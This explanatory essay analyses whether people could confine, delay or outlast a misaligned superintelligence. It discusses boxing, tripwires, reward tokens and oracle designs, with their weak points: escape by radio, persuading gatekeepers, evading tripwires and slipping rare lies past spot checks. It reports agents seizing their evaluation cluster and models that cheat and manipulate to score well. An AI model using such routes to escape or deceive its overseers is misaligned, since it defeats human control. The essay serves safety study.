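# Containing, delaying or escaping a superintelligence: could humans do more than postpone the outcome?

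## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, including strategy and research. Nobody has built one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known account of the idea, *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that such a system could have aims that conflict with those of its makers, and that people might then be unable to stop it.

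Suppose this happened, or was about to happen. People could still decline to build the system, or run it only on an isolated computer. If it got out, they could try to cut its power, withdraw into sealed shelters or, given enough time and money, leave the planet. Some of these moves might work for a while. The question is whether any of them would change the outcome or only delay it. Similarly, a besieged city's walls may delay its fall, but they won't prevent it unless a relieving army arrives or the besiegers leave.

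### Strength, aims and takeover

Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in capability large enough to give one agent complete control of the world. According to John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom divides safeguards into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which gives it aims that suit people. Engineers would have to put either kind in place before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, and it may then be impossible to impose any limit on it.

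An agent can have such an advantage without using it. Using it could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) cites a speculative estimate that a superintelligence would reach that position within forty years.

A system is *misaligned* when its aims conflict with those of the people it affects. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, calls a system aligned when its behaviour fits the values of some specific party, which could be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. A system can therefore serve its owner faithfully and still be misaligned for everyone else. Bostrom treats the difficulty as a variant of the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone hires an agent who has different interests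 and knows things the employer does not. For example, an agent hired to look at houses may skip the viewings and lie about it. With AI, the agent may also be far more capable than the person giving the instructions.

In November 2026, in the first of that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, offered a more concrete definition of the outcome to avoid. He uses *AI takeover* to mean that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth in the sense that humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have as little effect as one person opposing the US military. The definition doesn't require violence, speed, or a single system acting alone. It would also cover people willingly handing over power and later discovering that they can't take it back,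 a prospect the blogger Zvi discusses as "Handoverism" in *AI #196*.

*Loss of control* means that human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A takeover involves a loss of control, but a system could also escape its operators and run on rented servers for months without taking over.

### When people could act

Before a superintelligence exists, people can delay it. While it is running under its operators' control, they can confine it, and shut it down if something looks wrong. Once it is outside their control, shutting it down means finding and disabling every copy. The other options are then refuge (surviving somewhere sheltered) and flight (leaving for other planets or stars).

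Delay has one advantage over measures taken later, because a superintelligence that does not exist yet cannot resist. The obstacles are human, chiefly rival companies and governments. When Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, several competitors backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

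Confinement, or *boxing*, means running the system in an isolated environment with few channels to the outside. One strict form is an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. By this time the system exists and may work against the measures, though its operators still control the hardware. They also have a motive to relax the confinement, because a boxed system is less useful, and Danaher's summary for IEET notes that some sponsors and developers may not accept this. Confinement can also fail from the outside. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful model and then held it back for safety reasons, the model might leak or be stolen. Zvi (2026), commenting on his views in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, doubts that anyone could protect a model from a hostile state once it runs on several cloud services and a large share of the world's AI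 chips.

The distinction between a confined system and a loose one now applies to real events as well as thought experiments. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano, speaking to reporters in October, described the damage from this and similar events as "very small-scale harms".

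People would turn to refuge and flight last, but would have to prepare for them early. A self-sufficient shelter or settlement takes years to build, so builders would need to start while the superintelligence was still being planned. Motivation selection also has to happen early, because nobody can count on correcting the aims of a system that has already escaped and resists correction.

### Two ways to outrun something

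Outrunning a superintelligence could mean getting physically out of its reach, which keeps people safe only if it is slower than they are or has no interest in pursuing them. It could also mean staying ahead in capability, so that the superintelligence never becomes much stronger than those who oppose it.

Naudé recommends both, though his threat is an AI built by an alien civilization. He wants humanity to accelerate its own AI as a precaution, and to keep its economy growing until humanity can afford to build advanced AI and expand into the galaxy. His reasoning uses game theory. A civilization cannot be sure of another's intentions or rule out that the other will make a sudden leap in technology. In a simple model where a first strike removes the danger and waiting risks destruction, each civilization does best to stay silent, and to strike as soon as it discovers another.

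The argument for speed assumes that the rival AI exists whatever humans do. That is true of an alien AI, if there is one, so a faster programme at home can only narrow the gap. But a superintelligence made by humans would exist because of such a programme, and racing to stay ahead of it may be how people come to build it. The idea of staying ahead still applies in a narrower form, in which people try to keep the AI systems they trust at least as capable as the ones they do not. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano acknowledges risks in not using these systems while other people, companies and nations do.

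### Postponing and lasting safety

*Postponing* means delaying a loss without changing whether it eventually happens. If a treaty holds off superintelligence for twenty years and then lapses, and nobody has become any better at aligning such a system, a disaster due in 2030 happens in 2050 instead. The people who lived through those twenty years gained a great deal, but the final outcome is the same.

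*Lasting safety* is a state in which the chance of never losing control stays well above zero however long one waits. This requires less than certainty. If humanity faced a one-in-three risk of losing control during a few dangerous decades and practically none after that, its chance of never losing control would stay near two in three, which would count as lasting safety. A small risk that stayed the same every year would not count, as the arithmetic in the next section shows.

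Many proposals that sound like postponement would hold AI back until some other work is finished. Naudé describes an "AI Nanny", which would box AI in until researchers solve the alignment problem, and quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's verdict from 2012 that "nobody has any idea how to do such a thing". Christiano would have developers pause frontier algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let a given capability run on less computing power, until security and alignment are ready for the next step. Such a delay does more than postpone the outcome only if the work gets done in the meantime, because its results then outlast the delay.

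### What the question takes for granted

The question makes three separate assumptions: that a superintelligence is possible, that it would be hostile or indifferent to people, and that it would be much stronger than they are. Naudé distinguishes a capability claim, that AI may become powerful enough to do enormous damage, from a value claim, that its values may not match humanity's. Christiano's forecast also separates capability from values. He told reporters in October that within six to 18 months there might be AI systems that humanity could hardly prevail against if they wanted to escape human control or fight, which leaves open whether they would want to.

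Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover, or soon after it because they could no longer keep their environment habitable. The later deaths could result from indifference alone. He traces the conflict itself to training rather than malice. In his account, training rewards models for high scores, and they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

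At the end of 2026, AI systems are strongest where a computer can check the answer. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no human yet fully understands it. Models do worse where the work calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations for an update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its staff found none of the designs useful, according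 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

People disagree about how far this is from superintelligence. Christiano sees a "high risk" of a takeover within three years, and roughly even odds of one if companies build AI by the fastest and easiest route. He says he has no quantitative model and that any such number is a subjective opinion. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he was saying that the risk for the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%.

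One reason for the shift was a METR study, which found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though human researchers were still in charge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in comments reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He also conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes the work harder for others to check.

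In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the inference from curves like these. He was responding to METR's best-known measure, which is how long a software task takes a human when a model can complete it half of the time. Claude Mythos had just reached about sixteen hours. Marcus objected that half is a low bar and that software is only one field, and he saw no evidence that the model was an important step towards broad superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the benchmark badly overstates what the systems can do.

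OpenAI's own numbers give Naam some support. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. That is far short of a 50% success rate on sixteen-hour tasks, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. But both rates had at least doubled in seven months, from 23% and 13% in March.

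Other doubts concern whether a powerful system would become hostile and unbeatable. Zvi, who shares much of Christiano's alarm, suspects that many people do not believe an incident like the one at Hugging Face could snowball into something humanity could not recover from. He lists ways a larger incident might end well: the AI might collect its reward and take no interest in further control, it might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice in time. None of these is guaranteed, but each would make the assumption of hostility or of overwhelming strength false. The objections from Marcus and Naam instead concern present systems and the next few years. If Marcus and Naam are right, people have longer to act before there is a superintelligence to confine.

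## Why time usually favours the stronger side

Extra time most helps the side that grows faster. A misaligned superintelligence would begin with little more than the computers it ran on, while people would hold the power stations, factories and armies. Those who worry about such a system expect power to shift towards it, because it could think quickly, copy itself, improve its own design and gather resources.

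### How an AI could gain ground

*Plenty of room above us* (2011) lists the advantages a machine could have over a human brain, starting with hardware. Axons, the fibres that connect nerve cells, carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower. A machine can send signals about four million times as fast, though this doesn't mean it would think four million times as fast. The brain also can't quickly perform a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it relies on doing many things in parallel. A computer can work in parallel and also run long sequences quickly. Finally, the skull limits the size of a brain, while an AI could fill a building or a city.

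The ability to copy AI systems may matter more than their speed. A trained model is a file, so a second copy needs only more hardware and starts with all the skills of the first, whereas a human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. According to BetaKit, Christiano said in his second Hinton Lecture that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

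Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and train their successors, which then do the same work better. Christiano worries about this because, by his account, AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than had been made in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, the field that produces AI. He grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and is limited by shortages of computing power. Even so, Infobae reports that in two months he raised his odds of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, based on data that he says should be treated with low confidence. He also cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems now do around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

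A capable system could also acquire resources it did not start with. Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where AIs might have the advantage over humanity. Gains in one area can lead to gains in another, and this kind of growth compounds. For example, a system could use stolen or earned money to rent computing power and run more copies of itself, which could then earn or steal more money.

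### How much time a setback buys

A simple model shows how compounding growth changes the effect of a delay. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast a hostile superintelligence would grow.

Let A stand for the AI's resources and H for humanity's, counting computing power, machines, money and influence together. If A grows at a rate a and H at a rate b, the ratio A/H grows at the net rate g = a − b. Now suppose people destroy all but 1/k of the AI's resources. The AI regains its old relative strength after t years, when exp(gt) = k, so the delay is

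t = ln(k) / g.

If the ratio doubles every six months, g is about 1.39 per year. Destroying 90% of the AI's resources (k = 10) then delays the outcome by about 1.7 years. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 1.7 years, although the last hidden copies are probably much harder to find than the first.

| Share destroyed | Ratio doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
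| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 99.9% | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |

Humanity's head start shrinks in the same way. An AI that began with a millionth of humanity's resources would catch up in ten years at the six-month doubling rate. A military rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If that applied here, it would add less than ten months. The delay grows only with the logarithm of a one-off advantage, but it is inversely proportional to the growth rate g, so halving g doubles every figure in the table.

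People could strike more than once. If a strike every τ years leaves the AI with 1/k of its resources, the ratio of its resources to humanity's shrinks over time only if ln(k) is larger than gτ, where g is the ratio's annual growth rate between strikes. If each strike destroys 90% of the AI's resources and the ratio doubles every six months, people would have to strike more often than every 20 months. One strike a year would cut the ratio to 40% of its previous level each time, and to about 1% of its original level after five years. With one strike every two years, the ratio would rise by 60% each cycle and reach about ten times its original level after ten years.

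This assumes that the fifth strike works as well as the first. An AI that had survived four strikes would have good reason to spread out and hide, and a strike that destroyed only half its resources would delay it by just six months.

People could change the outcome in two ways. They could destroy every copy of the AI, leaving nothing to regrow unless somebody built another such system. Or they could ensure that the AI grows no faster than they do, by slowing its growth or speeding up their own. For instance, as long as an AI needs human workers to keep its machines running, it cannot outgrow people for long.

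### Limits on growth and on intelligence

A growth rate like this cannot last. Doubling every six months multiplies a quantity by about a million in ten years and a trillion in twenty. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point about economies in *High risk, low reward*. If world income per head grew from $12,000 at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 11,000 years.

The outcome for people depends on where the AI's growth stops. If the AI levelled off at half of humanity's strength, it might never be able to win a direct contest. A limit of a hundred times humanity's strength would hardly change the delays in the table, because the contest would be over long before the limit slowed the AI's growth much.

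Growth might also be slower than thinking speed suggests, because research involves waiting for things like cells to divide and factories to be built. If waiting takes up a tenth of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast, and if it takes up half, only twice as fast. (This is Amdahl's law.) Many copies can run many experiments at once, but that doesn't help when one experiment depends on the result of another. Limits like these lower g without making it negative. BetaKit reports that Christiano accepts that the current pace of AI progress cannot continue indefinitely, but he sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years and thinks another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

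A different kind of limit comes from chaos theory. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts explain why even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, could not predict everything. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. Weather simulations, for example, do well for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess from historical averages. Perfect measurement would solve the problem, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules it out at the scale of atoms.

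In AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Because this growth is exponential, measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces (ln(1000)/ln(5)). Destroying more of a growing AI helps little for the same reason.

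Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though whether the brain as a whole does is an open question. If they are right, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. They don't claim that intelligence would become useless, since the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

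Critics accept that chaos limits prediction but question how much this matters. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that a capable system asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't rely on predicting the unpredictable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that control can replace prediction, since someone who can steer events as they unfold has less need to forecast far ahead. A driver, for instance, can reach a destination without knowing where every other car will be in ten minutes. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* concludes that the limits are real but do not prevent a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

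These replies seem right about the contest, since chaos limits both sides and a superintelligence only has to be better than people. Some skills do have a low ceiling, such as tic-tac-toe, which nobody can play better than a careful child. AI Impacts notes that if people were already close to the ceiling on many skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI, their disadvantage might be small. But this would have to be true of the skills that decide a struggle for control, such as breaking into computers or designing machines, and chaos theory doesn't show that it is.

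### Capability and power

The growth model assumes that a more capable system will also acquire more power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they focus on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that a loss of control would require two steps. Rising capability would have to give AI systems power, and that power would have to escape human control. Writers who expect superintelligence tend to treat the first step as unavoidable and concentrate on alignment, so that a powerful system will not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can access and do.

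Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the usual comparison between an AI and an unaided human. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, which comes from knowledge and tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing because the machine's speed decides the game. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

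They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stress self-interest because some tests of persuasion ask for little. In one evaluation, people only had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the savanna never selected for accurate forecasting, so we have no reason to think people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he assumes a biological view of ability, which they reject. Better polling, training and software also improve human forecasts, and AI can help with some of this.

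In the growth model, this is a claim about g. If every advance in AI also strengthens the people who use it, H grows along with A and the gap may never open. The guide adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and slow-moving organisations, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary business uses, where a bank can decide what its software may access and a badly controlled product loses customers. It is weaker where AI gains power that nobody decided to grant it. In the Hugging Face incident, a small case, the agents went from capability to power without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics, yet an imbalance of power would matter most in an armed conflict. They also write that they do not know what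 comes after the world they describe.

Their guide says the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's more recent finding about the speed-up at Anthropic makes that claim harder to defend, though people still direct the research. *AI is not normal technology* accepts their points about benchmarks and slow adoption, but argues that they understate how far AI could change what it means to be human.

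Defenders have sometimes kept up with attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson mentions guns and armour, locks and lockpicks, and viruses and antivirus software, and says such races normally end in a new equilibrium without destroying the world. But both sides in those races were human and could copy each other's methods, so neither improved faster than the other for long. The precedent would be a poor guide to superintelligence unless people had AI systems they could trust that improved as quickly as the hostile one.

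### The chance of never failing

The growth model says how long a single setback lasts. It does not say how likely a protection is to survive for a century. For that, the useful quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that protection fails, given that it has held so far. If the hazard at time t is h(t), the chance S of getting through T years without a failure is

S(T) = exp(−∫ h(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

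The integral is the total accumulated hazard. The numbers here are again only illustrative. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of still being safe drops to one half after 69 years and to less than 1% after 500. At 5% a year, it drops to one half after 14 years. Small weaknesses can produce such rates. If a confined system gets one serious opportunity to escape each month, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the hazard is about 1.2% a year.

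A shrinking hazard, by contrast, can allow lasting safety. Suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year and falls continuously at a rate of 5% a year. The total hazard over all future time is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the chance of never failing is exp(−0.4), or about 67%, much like the two-in-three example in the previous section.

But a falling hazard gives lasting safety only if the hazard summed over all future years is finite. Suppose it again starts at 2%, but falls to half that after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60, and so on. The hazard approaches zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit. The chance of still being safe is 49% after a century, 21% after a thousand years and 8% after ten thousand, and it keeps falling towards zero.

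Some risks don't depend on time. Bostrom distinguishes a *state risk*, which grows with the time spent in a condition, from a *step risk*, which people take once, when they make a transition. An asteroid impact is a state risk, because each year without a defence adds to the total chance of being hit. Switching on the first superintelligence could be a step risk. If p is the chance that this step goes wrong, the chance of surviving both kinds of risk is (1 − p) × exp(−H), where H is the total hazard from state risks.

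Delay reduces p only if people use the time to prepare, while waiting adds to the state risk from everything else that could go wrong. The best length of a delay therefore depends on how fast preparation reduces p.

Infobae reports that Christiano's September forecast put the chance of AI takeover at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures imply a hazard of about 4% in the first year and about 6% a year in the next two, so the hazard rises, at least in the short run. The forecast doesn't cover later years, and philosophers disagree about whether the hazard is likely to fall eventually.

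### Does a dangerous period end?

Many people who think humanity is in great danger also think the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, in which technology has run ahead of wisdom, and supposed that some civilisations get through it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad criticises that assumption at length. He mainly disputes the claim that reducing the risk of human extinction has astronomical value, but he also questions what reason anyone has to expect the risk to fall.

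He starts with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a pessimistic risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, because humanity probably won't last long enough for it to be worth more. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so halving this century's risk has the same value whether it begins at 20% or at 2%.

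To get a larger answer, a pessimist has to assume that the risk will fall. Thorstad supposes that it stays at r per century for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level. Most of the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then comes from the term r(1 − r)^(N − 1) × f × V, where V is the value of a safe future. This term shrinks quickly as N grows. If r is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life when the high risk lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century. With the same later risk, it is worth less than half a century if the high risk lasts twenty centuries. If the high risk lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%, it is worth 1.6 centuries.

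In the paper's example, someone who faces a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend, and can expect a long life afterwards, should try hard to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do. For the effort to be worthwhile, the dangerous period has to be short and the risk after it very low.

The same conditions must hold for a temporary delay to lead to lasting safety. Thorstad points out that the pessimists' own reasoning suggests the risk will rise. They think it is high because people have invented powerful technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful still.

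Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the annual hazard to fall. The first is growing wisdom, which he finds thin on detail. The philosopher Toby Ord hopes that humanity will acquire civilisational virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so merging all countries into a single actor would multiply the importance given to survival by at most about twenty. Even if this cut the hazard by the same factor, from 1% a year to 0.05%, the chance of remaining safe would fall to one half after about 1,400 years instead of 69. That would be a very long postponement, but it would not make safety permanent.

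The second reason is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model divides society into a sector that produces goods and one that produces safety. The hazard is δ × C^ε × H^(−β), where C is the output of goods, H here is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, another unit of consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so an ideal society moves resources into safety. The hazard may rise at first, but it then falls exponentially.

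A short calculation connects this with the 67% in the earlier example. If C grows at a rate c and H at a rate s, the hazard changes at the rate εc − βs. With ε and β both 1, goods growing at 2% a year and safety at 7%, the hazard falls by 5% a year. So the model can produce lasting safety if safety keeps growing fast enough. According to a comment under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the conclusion depends mainly on the assumptions that safety research lowers risk exponentially and that it does so quickly. The commenter had not checked this formally.

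Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it fits the risks that pessimists fear most. It suits risks driven by consumption, such as climate change, but the danger from AI comes from advances in technology, which the safety sector also uses. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. The result also assumes that society divides its resources ideally, although each country would rather let others pay for global safety.

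The last of the three reasons is that humanity will spread to other planets, but he thinks this would offer little protection against misaligned AI in the near term.

Thorstad finds these arguments inconclusive, but he does not show that the danger will continue. For lack of space, he also leaves aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by bringing civilisation under a single entity that could manage the other risks.

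*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is not a state risk that humanity runs again and again. Either superintelligence is impossible and will never kill anyone, or humanity faces the transition once and may survive it. The reply quotes Talbot Page's line that "there is only one 'trial.'" A benign superintelligence in charge might then neutralise the remaining risks, though the reply grants Thorstad that this protection would have to be permanent.

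The first half of this holds only under certain conditions. Whether superintelligence is possible has a single answer, but the risk of disaster can recur with each system built. If ten companies and governments each built one independently, with a 5% chance of disaster each time, the chance that all ten went well would be about 60%, and further systems would lower it again. The step would happen only once if the first success prevented later failures. The reply relies on the benign superintelligence to do this, so that system would have to be aligned and stay aligned.

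People who built a misaligned superintelligence and managed to confine it would not have completed the step safely, because they would face a state risk for as long as the system was running.

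## Confining a superintelligence: the proposals and their limits

Bostrom describes several ways for operators to limit a superintelligence that still runs on their machines. Danaher's summary for IEET groups them as boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. None changes a misaligned system's goals, so each has to keep working for as long as the system runs.

### Sealing the system in

An AI takes in information through an input channel and acts through an output channel, which might be a robot arm or just text on a screen. Boxing restricts these channels, and Bostrom distinguishes physical from informational boxing.

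Physical boxing is meant to stop the system from operating machinery, building things or sending itself to another computer. Operators remove its network connection and any moving parts, and leave it one output channel. They would also need to shield it, because a computer can produce radio waves by moving electrons in its processors. A Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio signals, might be enough.

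*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on confined systems that answer questions, also proposes housing the AI in a concrete bunker, with high explosives that a gatekeeper could set off. It favours crude physical barriers because an AI could conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

Physical boxing works only if the designers have thought of every route out. Danaher asks how many readers had thought of radio waves as one before he mentioned them. Bostrom considers physical boxing a simple solution, but suspects it has other weaknesses nobody has noticed and could make people overconfident.

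*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes a more relaxed view from the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This is a fair point about a system in a bunker with one power supply that people control, though switching off a system that has already escaped is much harder. Even in the bunker, somebody has to notice that something is wrong and decide to cut the power.

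Informational boxing restricts what the system can learn and what it can tell people, to keep it from reaching other computers or manipulating anyone. In the strictest version, people type questions and the system can only reply yes or no. Bostrom doubts that even this would isolate it completely, because the person at the keyboard still connects it to the outside world.

Limiting the information a superintelligence receives is hard, because a question also reveals something about the person asking it. For example, someone who asks for a cheaper way to make a particular vaccine reveals which disease worries them and roughly what their factories can do. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates this restriction as one of the less useful ones. People can't calculate how much a superintelligence could work out from their questions, so they wouldn't know when they had revealed too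 much. The paper rates resetting the system after every run more highly, which prevents some long-term plans from carrying over.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more elaborate box, which he called a leakproof singularity. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of his talk, people would go slowly and create AI inside simulated worlds, with no outside input and no clues that its world was a simulation. They would watch what happened inside but hide their reactions from the AI, since it might otherwise learn how to persuade them to let it out.

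A simulation that nobody could look into would leak nothing, but it would also be pointless. Chalmers's version therefore lets people observe the simulation, which also lets the AI influence the outside world through what they see. If engineers saw a better battery in the simulation and built it, the AI inside would have changed the outside world. Chalmers later wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would do so.

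### Incentives, stunting and tripwires

Incentive methods leave the system able to act but give it reasons to behave well. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to cooperate with other AIs, or one that grows up in human society and absorbs its norms. The economist Robin Hanson, cited in *Superintelligence 13*, thinks it matters more for AIs to live under the same institutions as people than to have the right values. He argues that people trust their neighbours without being sure they share the same values. This comparison is less reassuring if an AI is too powerful for any institution to punish.

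Bostrom's most precise proposal uses cryptographic reward tokens, which are secret numbers the AI values above everything else. The operators create the tokens before they build the AI and destroy them if it tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of the maximum utility it could get, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Bostrom supposes the AI sees at least a 2% risk of losing the next token if it misbehaves and less than a 1% risk if it cooperates.

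If the utility still available is 1, the next token is worth 0.99 and all the later ones together are worth 0.01. Misbehaving adds more than one percentage point to the risk of losing the next token, so it reduces the AI's expected utility from that token by more than 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A plot would have to raise the expected value of the later tokens by more than 99% of their maximum value to make up for this loss, so long-term schemes would almost never benefit the AI.

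But the 2% is the AI's own estimate, and an AI that expected to cheat unnoticed would put it lower. It might also endanger everyone by taking precautions against the token holders falling ill, making a mistake or losing power. Bostrom adds that people may be unable to tell whether the AI's work is good for them, so they could reward harmful work. The scheme also requires the AI to want the tokens above all else. Its designers would therefore have to succeed in choosing its aims, and Danaher finds the method hard to separate from motivation selection.

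The AI might also suspect that it is living in a simulation and behave as it thinks the simulators would like. Bostrom calls this anthropic capture. It requires nothing of the operators, but they can't rely on it, and he lists the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation among the reasons reward tokens might fail.

Stunting means weakening the system itself, by running it on slow hardware, cutting its memory or limiting what it knows, to keep it from becoming capable enough to defeat its operators. This can work only if there is a level at which the system is capable enough to be useful but too weak to be dangerous, and the operators can find that level. Stunting the system too much leaves them with ordinary software, but if they stunt it too little, it may overcome the handicap.

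Limiting what a system knows is also difficult. Operators could give it only facts about peptide chemistry, but the data might contain hints about the outside world, and a superintelligence might work out more by reasoning alone. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposes keeping certain subjects, including programming, from an AI so that it would need weeks to learn hacking if it escaped. Another replies that understanding structured code is probably part of general intelligence, so a system without it might not be generally intelligent.

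Tripwires are tests and sensors that signal when the operators should shut the system down. They do not restrict it directly. A behavioural tripwire detects signs of attempted escape, such as a radio signal. An ability tripwire goes off when the system gains a new skill or improves suspiciously fast. A content tripwire goes off when the system's internal processing changes, for instance in how it represents its goals. Tripwires work only if the warning comes early enough, the system does not find a way around them, and the operators act on them. Bostrom thinks developers might lose patience with alarms that kept interrupting their work.

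Operators can also set a trap by leaving something the AI wants somewhere it is not allowed to go. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* compares this to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which was a worthwhile test only because Adam and Eve were less clever than God. Such a trap might catch an AI early in its development, but a superintelligence would recognise it.

According to the paper, a more promising method is to check a random sample of answers, chosen after the system has given them. If people checked a thousand answers and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers were wrong. This would be good evidence that the system is generally reliable, but it would offer little protection against a rare, deliberate lie. If one answer in ten thousand were such a lie, a sample of a thousand would contain none of them about 90% of the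 time.

### Oracles and the price of usefulness

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, combines several of these restrictions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and wrote that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

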